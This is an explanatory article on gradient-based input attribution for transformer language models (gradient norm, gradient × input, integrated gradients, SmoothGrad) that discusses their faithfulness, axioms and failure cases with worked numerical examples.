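# Gradient-based input attribution for transformer language models: what it measures and where it is unreliable

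## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to its input words?

Gradient-based input attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a neural language model. These methods give each word, or piece of a word, in the input a score for how much it mattered to a given output. The score depends on the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if the vector that represents the word in the model changed slightly. The methods don't require retraining the model, and people use them on both classifiers and large models that generate text.

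In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained a simple recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The network classified the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. Attributing that output to the input words means identifying which words caused it.

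An attribution is meant to explain how the network reached its verdict, and the network may have done so without relying on "hate", the word a human reader would point to. The attribution is a list of numbers, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each word. Software usually displays them as a heat map, with stronger colour behind the higher-scoring words. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, call this kind of explanation local because it covers one decision on one input, not the model's general behaviour. It also covers only one output at a time, so the same sentence has different lists of scores for "very negative" and "neutral".

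### From words to a logit

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers learned in training, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a stack of layers updates these vectors. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

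Each layer has two blocks, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both as adding something to the hidden state. The attention block comes first. For position $i$, an attention head compares the hidden state there with the hidden states at the positions it may look at. A function called softmax then converts the comparisons into positive shares that sum to one, the attention weights $a_{ij}$. With these the head collects

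$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix learned in training. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their outputs. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information from one token's position to another. The feed-forward block, which comes second, works on each position alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix.

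Each block adds its result to the hidden state rather than replacing it. This residual connection gives the original embedding a direct path to the top of the stack. The model also rescales vectors with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Early transformers such as BERT normalise after each block, and newer ones normalise before it. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

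BERT is an *encoder*, so every position can use information from every other position. To classify a text, BERT places a special token in front of it, and a small final layer turns the last hidden state at that token's position into one raw score, or *logit*, per class. Llama is a *decoder*, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. In both cases, the output to explain is a single number, the logit (or sometimes the probability) of one class or one next token.

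### What a gradient is, and how one pass finds it for every token

If the logit were a weighted sum of the inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, nobody would need a special method. The weights would tell how strongly each input acts. A transformer is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any particular input a smooth function looks almost straight, and the gradient is the list of slopes of that straight approximation:

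$$f(x') \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

Each entry of $\nabla f(x)$ gives the rise in the logit per unit increase in one number of one embedding, with all the other numbers held fixed. Suppose that raising the first number in the embedding of "hate" by 0.01 raises the "negative" logit by 0.03. The slope is then 3. The derivative has to be taken at the embedding because a word cannot change by a hundredth, whereas a vector can. (The slightly shifted vector will usually not be the embedding of any word, which is one reason to be careful about what the slope means.)

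Li and colleagues used embeddings of 60 numbers, so their nine-word sentence has 540 slopes. The backward pass computes them all at once, whereas nudging each number in turn would mean running the network another 540 times. The model first runs forward and stores its intermediate results, and the backward pass then works down from the chosen logit. By the chain rule, the slope of the logit with respect to a layer's input is the slope with respect to that layer's output, multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the input. The slopes at each layer therefore give those at the layer below, down to the embeddings. When a hidden state feeds several later positions through attention, the contributions from the different routes are added. One backward pass is enough for every token because all tokens share the upper part of this calculation.

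Training a network uses the same algorithm, backpropagation. Training computes the slopes of the error with respect to the model's weights and uses them to adjust the weights, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes of the output with respect to the input.

The gradient for each token is a vector, so attribution methods reduce it to a single score. The *gradient norm* takes the vector's length, and *gradient × input* takes its dot product with the token's embedding. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, then takes the dot product of that average with the difference between the actual and reference embeddings.

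### From pictures to text

The technique came to language from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and computed the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to every pixel. The sizes of these gradients, drawn as an image, form a *saliency map*. A large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. As a practical check, they used the maps to locate objects, although the network was trained only on class labels, and got 46.4% top-5 error in a 2013 competition. The winning system, which was built for the task, got 29.9%.

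A year later Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied the idea to film reviews. They gave their network the opposite of its own prediction as if it were the true label, and differentiated the resulting error. Because a word is represented by a vector rather than a single number like a pixel, they took the derivative with respect to the word's presence. This equals the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, which is gradient × input. They scored whole sentences in the same way and kept the highest-scoring ones. A separate, much simpler classifier reached 82.84% accuracy when it read at most a fifth of each review's sentences, against 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences. This shows that the extracts kept the sentiment, but not that the original network had relied on those sentences,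 since a different classifier read them.

Li and colleagues then applied plain gradient maps to sentence-level sentiment. For "I hate the movie", the maps for all three of their recurrent networks gave "hate" a high score and the other words low scores.

The same scores are still in everyday use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that draws heat maps for generated text and lets the user choose between saliency, integrated gradients and a method that hides parts of the input. The last is an ablation-based method. Such methods remove or replace tokens and record how the output changes. Attention-based methods instead use the attention weights, either raw or combined across layers, as importance scores. They are intuitive and need little compute, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that they do not directly measure a token's causal influence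 on the output.

All of these methods attribute an output to the input. A separate line of research attributes it to the model's internal components, such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks or neurons. A typical experiment replaces one component's activity with its activity from a run on a different text and measures how the output changes. Neither kind of attribution determines the other. For example, a researcher may know that "hate" drove a verdict without knowing which heads passed that information to later layers. Gradients can be used for both, because the backward pass goes through every internal state on its way to the embeddings.

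### What people want from the scores

People often want token scores for debugging. A classifier can do well on a standard test set by relying on misleading cues, and token scores are one way to detect this. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lukewarm review that a model classifies as positive because it mentions Spielberg, whose name appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training.

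Wang and colleagues built a search for such cues. They score every token with attention weights, though they note that integrated gradients would also work. They then look for tokens that rank high on one dataset and low on another, and swap each candidate for a near-synonym. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive. It seems sensible to use the token scores only to pick candidates, and to test them with the other two steps.

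Text generators produce more varied outputs to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied a method closely related to gradient × input to failures on benchmarks for instruction-following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, asking why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one. They found the scores informative for some failures but not others. Auditing is another reason to attribute outputs to inputs. Luo and colleagues read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to meaningful explanations of the logic behind automated decisions, and add that specialists want to check whether a model reaches correct answers for the right reasons.

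### Faithful or merely plausible

All of these uses require the scores to reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

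According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people cannot judge by looking at an explanation whether it reflects how the model reasons, because anyone who already knew that would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third property, which she calls utility.

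Some recent work still confuses faithfulness with plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients with two other methods on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and defines faithfulness by whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction. Integrated gradients comes out ahead, in part because it highlights words like "wonderful" and "engaging". Those highlights, from a small set of examples inspected by eye, are evidence of plausibility.

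Bastings and colleagues ran four common methods on one sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients gave it a middling one, and both gradient × input and LIME, an ablation-based method, gave it the lowest. Intuition is little help in deciding which is right. A surname expresses no sentiment, but a model that had learned to use "Spielberg" as a cue for sentiment could just as well have learned to use "Eastwood". A developer who suspected this would not know which method to believe.

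An attribution map can look plausible even after much of the model has been randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. The plain gradient's map changed substantially. In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled by then. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape shows in the map. Text has no outlines, but a reader of a text heat map expects certain words to matter, and a map that highlights those words will probably look right whether or not it reflects what the model learned.

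Li and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network's heat map was wrong for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." The map put all its emphasis on "the plot is interesting" and gave "I hate the movie" no credit. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the classification, even though its words had almost no gradient. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation of each word's contribution when the network's response is highly non-linear.

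## What do the gradient and gradient × input measure?

The gradient norm and gradient × input put "eastwood" at opposite ends of their rankings, although both scores come from the same gradient. The rankings differ because each score estimates the effect of a different change to the token's embedding.

Let $X$ stand for all the embeddings of a text, $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to $x_i$. If each embedding moves by some amount $\delta_i$, the straight-line approximation, also called the first-order Taylor expansion, gives

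$$f(X + \Delta) \approx f(X) + \nabla f(X) \cdot \Delta = f(X) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

The expansion leaves out every term that involves squares or products of the changes. Those terms are negligible when the changes are tiny but may dominate when they are large. To score a token, one has to choose a change $\delta_i$.

### A nudge or a removal

Suppose the embedding of one token moves a tiny distance $\varepsilon$. The output rises most if the embedding moves in the direction of the gradient $g_i$, and the rise is then $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$. So the gradient norm measures the most that a tiny move in any direction could change the output, per unit of distance.

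The usual norm is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Some papers use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which gives the largest possible effect when each entry of the embedding may separately change by up to $\varepsilon$. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) treats the two as separate methods.

Gradient × input asks about one particular change, which is a large one. Setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ moves the embedding all the way to the zero vector, and the expansion becomes

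$$f(X) - f(X \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx g_i \cdot x_i$$

The dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$ therefore estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were zero. It is also exactly the slope of the output at $s = 1$ when the embedding is multiplied by a scale factor $s$, where $s = 1$ gives the original embedding and $s = 0$ gives the zero vector. Denil and colleagues computed this slope when they differentiated with respect to a word's presence. Using it to estimate the fall in output assumes that the slope stays the same as $s$ goes from 1 to 0.

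*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. A person's capital in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is \$100,000 and $x_2$ is \$1,000. The gradient is 10 for $x_2$ and 1.05 for $x_1$, so the next dollar should go to $x_2$. The gradient × input scores are \$105,000 for $x_1$ and \$10,000 for $x_2$, which are the amounts each investment contributes to the final \$115,000. The gradient therefore helps someone decide how to change the output, while gradient × input shows where the output came from. Most people who look at a heat map of a text want to know where the output came from, but gradient × input uses the zero vector as its baseline, which is an odd stand-in for a missing word.

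### When the estimate is exact

If $f$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the terms the expansion leaves out are all zero, and gradient × input gives the exact effect of zeroing any token or group of tokens. In a transformer, the feed-forward blocks, LayerNorm and attention all break this condition. Attention breaks it by multiplying weights computed from the text by vectors computed from the same text.

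Multiplication alone can make gradient × input scores add up to more than the tokens' combined effect. Suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and the output is $ab = 6$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so both tokens score 6. Each score is correct for removing that token alone, because the output then drops to zero. But the scores add up to 12, and removing both tokens lowers the output by only 6.

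One remedy is to keep the next term of the expansion, which contains the second derivatives. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, does this for image classifiers and averages over every order in which the parts of the input could be removed. In the example above, removing either token first lowers the output by 6, and removing the other then changes nothing, so each token scores 3 on average and the scores correctly add up to 6. The correction needs only one more backward pass. It made little difference in Cai's experiments, where a composite quality score for one standard image network rose from 77.10 to 77.22. However, Cai applied it to the network's late layers, where less non-linearity remains to be corrected than between a transformer's embeddings and its output.

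*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) relates the gradient to any attribution method that meets three common requirements: the scores sum to the difference between the output on the input and on a baseline, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. For a smooth model, every such method equals the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder has a bound proportional to the model's greatest curvature, so it is zero for a linear model. The bound also grows with the number of input dimensions. A text has thousands, so the bound still allows these methods to disagree widely on a transformer.

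Ancona and colleagues proved something similar for a group of methods that includes gradient × input, integrated gradients and an ablation method that zeroes one feature at a time. The methods' scores correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case all the methods agree. Ancona and colleagues found that the methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow network trained on film reviews, and took this to mean that each word contributed independently of its context. Modern language models, in contrast, are useful largely because the contribution of each word depends on the others.

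*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, a 2016 paper on ablation, objects that derivative-based saliency makes the overly strong assumption that the decision score is a linear combination of the input features. The objection is right about gradient × input when people read it as the effect of removing a word. It is less damaging to the gradient norm, which doesn't need this assumption when people read it as sensitivity to tiny changes. But sensitivity to tiny changes leaves out most of what people want from an attribution. A decisive word can have almost no gradient if the function is flat around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem.

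### From many dimensions to one score

How a method combines a token's many slopes into one score looks like a detail of the software, but it can reverse a ranking.

Suppose token A has embedding (1, 2) and gradient (3, −1), and token B has embedding (2, 0.5) and gradient (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying each embedding by its gradient, entry by entry, gives (3, −2) for A and (1, 0.25) for B. Three common scores for these vectors are as follows.

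| Score | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3.16 | 0.71 | A |
| Gradient × input, summed (dot product) | 1 | 1.25 | B |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm of the products | 3.61 | 1.03 | A |

Only the dot product ranks B first. It adds A's two products, 3 and −2, which nearly cancel. The norm squares the products before adding them, which removes the minus sign and prevents the cancellation. But removing the whole token sets both entries to zero together, so the cancellation should count when estimating the effect of removal. The norm of the products does not estimate that effect.

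Another weakness of that norm is that it depends on the coordinate axes. If one rotates the embedding space so that A's embedding lies along the first axis, a network that begins with a matrix multiplication can absorb the rotation into the matrix and compute exactly the same outputs. The dot products and the gradients' L2 norms also stay the same. But the norm of the products falls from 3.61 to 1 for A and from 1.03 to 0.97 for B, which nearly erases A's clear lead.

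Papers use similar names for all of these, so the only safe way to know what a paper computed is to read its formula. In the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, gradient × input is the dot product, as it is in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). *GlobEnc* (2022) takes the L2 norm of the products and calls the result "saliency", a word that elsewhere usually means the plain gradient. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) tests two versions of gradient × input, the L2 norm of the products and the mean of their absolute values. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also reduces gradient × input with a mean or an L2 norm.

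Bastings and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They planted invented tokens in training texts, let those tokens determine the label, and checked that the trained models followed them. They then counted what share of the planted tokens each method put at the top of its ranking. On BERT, across nine combinations of dataset and planted rule, the gradient norm found between 87% and 100% of them, with almost no difference between L1 and L2. The plain mean of the gradient's entries found between 34% and 46%. Both scores use the same gradients, but in the mean the positive and negative slopes cancel. (The mean corresponds to raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, and there is no obvious reason to care about that direction.)

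The dot product also did badly on BERT, at 29% to 59%. On an LSTM, a recurrent network, it found every planted token when a single token determined the label, while the L2 gradient norm found only 37% on one of the three datasets. So neither score is better in general. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. Each result also comes from a single trained model. They did not test the norm of the products, so the dot product's poor results on BERT are not direct evidence about papers that use "gradient × input" to mean that norm.

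### What a sign means

A positive dot product means that shrinking the token's embedding slightly would lower the output, so the token supports the output. A negative one means the opposite. In the review "thin plot, but I loved it", "loved" should ideally get a positive score for the "positive" logit and "thin" a negative one. A norm can't show this difference because it is never negative. Both words could get high scores, which would show only that the output is sensitive to them.

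The gradient for "eastwood" may have been large and pointed away from the token's embedding, which would give a large norm and a strongly negative dot product. In that case, the model was sensitive to the name and the name counted against the prediction, so the two maps do not contradict each other. A developer who sorted the tokens by signed score and looked only at the top would have missed the name.

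The sign of a token's score depends on the convention used as well as on the model. Some software differentiates the training loss, which falls as the correct class becomes more probable, so tokens that support that class get negative scores. Denil and colleagues' method computes the loss with the reversed label, so supporting tokens get positive scores.

It is also unclear how far to trust the sign of a score in a large network. Ancona and colleagues found that on a complex image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, got clearer maps for photographs by discarding the signs. They suggest that the sign depends on context in photographs. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.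 They also point out that after multiplication by the input, a black pixel stored as zero always scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Embeddings are rarely zero, but the dot product scales with their length, so a token with a short embedding needs a larger gradient to get the same score.

### Which output to differentiate

So far $f$ has been "the output", but a classifier offers at least three candidates for each class $c$: the logit $z_c$, the probability $p_c$, and the logarithm of that probability. Softmax connects them, and the chain rule gives

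$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the same expression without the leading $p_c$.

The logit's gradient shows what raises the score of class $c$, regardless of what happens to the other classes. The probability's gradient shows what raises that score relative to the scores of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. A token that raises every logit at the same rate therefore gets a high score from the logit's gradient and zero from the probability's. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this to argue against logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. Two trained models can therefore give the same probabilities everywhere near an input but have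 very different logit gradients, and so different heat maps.

The case against probabilities is that their gradients shrink when the model is confident. With two classes the formula reduces to

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\,(1 - p_c)\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_{\text{other}})$$

The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99, and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Cai shows an image that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map based on the logit highlighted the animal, but the map based on the probability did not. In another image, of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not.

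Log-probabilities solve only half of this problem. Their gradient lacks the leading $p_c$, so it no longer vanishes when the chosen class is improbable. This is useful for language models, where the next token may have a probability of a few percent. But the weights $p_k$ of the other classes still go to zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, so a confident prediction still has a tiny gradient. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities on images and saw few noticeable differences from plain probabilities.

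For one text and two classes, the shrinkage is mostly harmless because every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor, which preserves the ranking until rounding errors interfere. This explains why Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between logit and probability made little difference to the gradient norm and gradient × input: their models had two classes and computed the probability from a single logit. The shrinkage matters when comparing or averaging scores across texts, because confident predictions then hardly count. With many classes, the ranking itself can change. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general but logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which clearly include methods that take one gradient at the input. Using the logit seems sensible for confident predictions, but a token with a high score may also raise the logits of rival classes. Researchers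 studying text generators often address this by differentiating the difference between two chosen logits.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient describes the function at a single point, and the slopes of a large network can change sharply over very short distances. Smilkov and colleagues added so little noise to a photograph that a person could not see the change and the network's classification stayed the same, yet the slopes for a single pixel varied widely along the way. They suspected that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from such fluctuations. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

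$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} f(X + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best for photographs, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. Smilkov and colleagues evaluated the maps by eye, checking in 200 images whether the highlights fell on the object. Their check showed that the maps became more plausible but didn't test whether they became more faithful. The researchers acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be what the network uses.

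For text, the noise is added to the embeddings, as in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Zhang and colleagues average the gradient vectors before taking the norm, so gradients that keep changing direction cancel out. For example, if two samples give a token the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the norm of their average is 0, whereas the average of their norms is 1.

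Smoothing adds noise to the input, and a word embedding with noise added is almost never the embedding of a word, whereas a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. Even for images, *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains after smoothing to samples outside the valid range of inputs. With text, nearly every sample is invalid in this sense, and it is hard to say how much noise is too much. Zhang and colleagues propose averaging over similar real texts from the dataset instead, raising a token's score if similar words have large gradients in those texts. This avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but the score then partly describes other texts. *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as ways to find influential tokens in large language models and models that also process images, and found integrated gradients the most reliable.

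Smoothing also gives up some of the plain gradient's speed, which is its main practical advantage. SmoothGrad with 50 samples needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes instead of one of each, and an ablation method that removes one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token. In Cai's timings for 50,000 images, a gradient method took 30 minutes, while one that reruns the network on many masked copies of each image took over 32 hours. For a text generator, even the fastest method needs 200 backward passes to explain every token of a 200-token answer.

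## What does integrated gradients add, and what does it assume?

An input can cause all of a model's output and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient × input are also zero, even though $x$ is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A film review with ten words of praise may saturate a sentiment classifier in the same way. Once the classifier's output is near its maximum, slightly more or less praise barely changes it, so each of the ten words gets a score near zero.

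Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the input, rather than using only the slope at the input. The slope is 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and 0 from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Potts (2022) runs this example in a Stanford course notebook, where gradient × input gives 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, while integrated gradients gives 0 and 1.

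Averaging also prevents the double counting in the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, where the gradient × input scores added up to 12 for an output of 6. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along is $(2t, 3t)$. The slope for $x_1$ there is $3t$, which averages 1.5 over the line, so $x_1$ scores $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The slope for $x_2$ is $2t$, which averages 1, so $x_2$ scores $3 \times 1 = 3$, and the two scores add up to the output of 6.

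### The formula and its axioms

For a text, let $X'$ stand for the baseline embeddings, with $x'_i$ as the baseline for token $i$, and let $g_i(\cdot)$ be the gradient for that token at a given point. Its score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i\big(X' + t\,(X - X')\big)\, dt$$

All the tokens move from baseline to input together. If the baseline is zero and the gradient is constant along the line, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

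*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the formula with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. It uses axioms because the tests the researchers could think of did not separate the attribution method's mistakes from the model's oddities. The *sensitivity* axiom requires that if the input and baseline differ only in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradient × input violates this axiom in the saturation example.

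*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently engineers built them. The paper compares these two networks:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks always give the same output. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the layers by special rules, avoid saturation but give the two networks different scores. Gradients are the same for both networks because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

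*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to $f(X) - f(X')$, the difference between the outputs on the input and on the baseline. The proof is short. Let $h(t) = f(X' + t(X - X'))$ be the output a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

$$h'(t) = \sum_i g_i\big(X' + t(X - X')\big) \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $f(X) - f(X')$.

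The original paper assumes only that the network is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough to guarantee completeness. The function $\max(x, y)$, for example, is differentiable everywhere except on the line $x = y$, but the path may run along that line. They prove completeness for networks whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, if the network is differentiable at almost every point of the path. BERT and Llama use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so the gap does not matter for them in practice.

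Completeness constrains the total of the scores, but not how a method divides it. A method that gave the entire difference to the first word of every text would also satisfy completeness. Even when integrated gradients divides the total sensibly, a score of zero doesn't show that removing the token would leave the output unchanged. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. But setting only $x_2$ to zero would also lower the output from 1 to 0.

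The Shapley–Shubik method comes from economics and, like Cai's correction, averages over every order of the inputs. It gives each input a half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post that defends integrated gradients, doubted that attributions need completeness and thought no sensible method could have it. The reply was that scores without any such constraint hardly count as attributions. The commenter has a point when inputs interact. In the product example, removing either input reduces the output from 6 to 0, so any scores that add up to 6 must understate the effect of at least one removal.

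### Adding up the steps

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so software samples $m$ evenly spaced points on the line and averages their gradients:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\Big(X' + \tfrac{k}{m}(X - X')\Big)$$

In the saturation example, five steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 steps the score is 0.99.

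Completeness provides a check on this error, since the sum of the scores can be compared with $f(X) - f(X')$, which takes two forward passes to compute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends adding steps until the two roughly agree, and reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring them within 5%. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly non-linear. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, as does each SmoothGrad sample.

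The check detects only numerical error. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, which reduced the gap from 0.304 to 0.055. The scores were hardly any better at identifying the words that mattered, since removing the top-scored fifth of the tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.352, compared with 0.345 before.

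### Is the straight line the only choice?

The proof of completeness works for any smooth route from baseline to input, not just a straight line. Methods that integrate gradients along such a route are called path methods, and they can assign completely different scores to the same input. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$. On a chart with $x_1$ across and $x_2$ up, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the route and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. For a route from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, the two areas always form a rectangle of area 6. The straight route splits this evenly, giving 3 to each variable. A route that first raises $x_2$ to 3 and then raises $x_1$ to 2 gives all 6 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

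*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that the axioms lead to the straight line. It adds two requirements to completeness and implementation invariance, one about features the model ignores and one about sums of models, which are much the same as those Taimeskhanov and Garreau use. Citing a theorem about sharing the costs of a joint project, it concludes that only path methods satisfy all four. It then argues that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.

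Both parts of the argument have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, a participant who demands more never makes the project cheaper, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input grows, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also admits routes that double back, which the theorem had excluded.

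Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding an axiom that no input may get a negative score if moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. Even with this addition, the axioms allow methods that average over many paths, including Shapley–Shubik.

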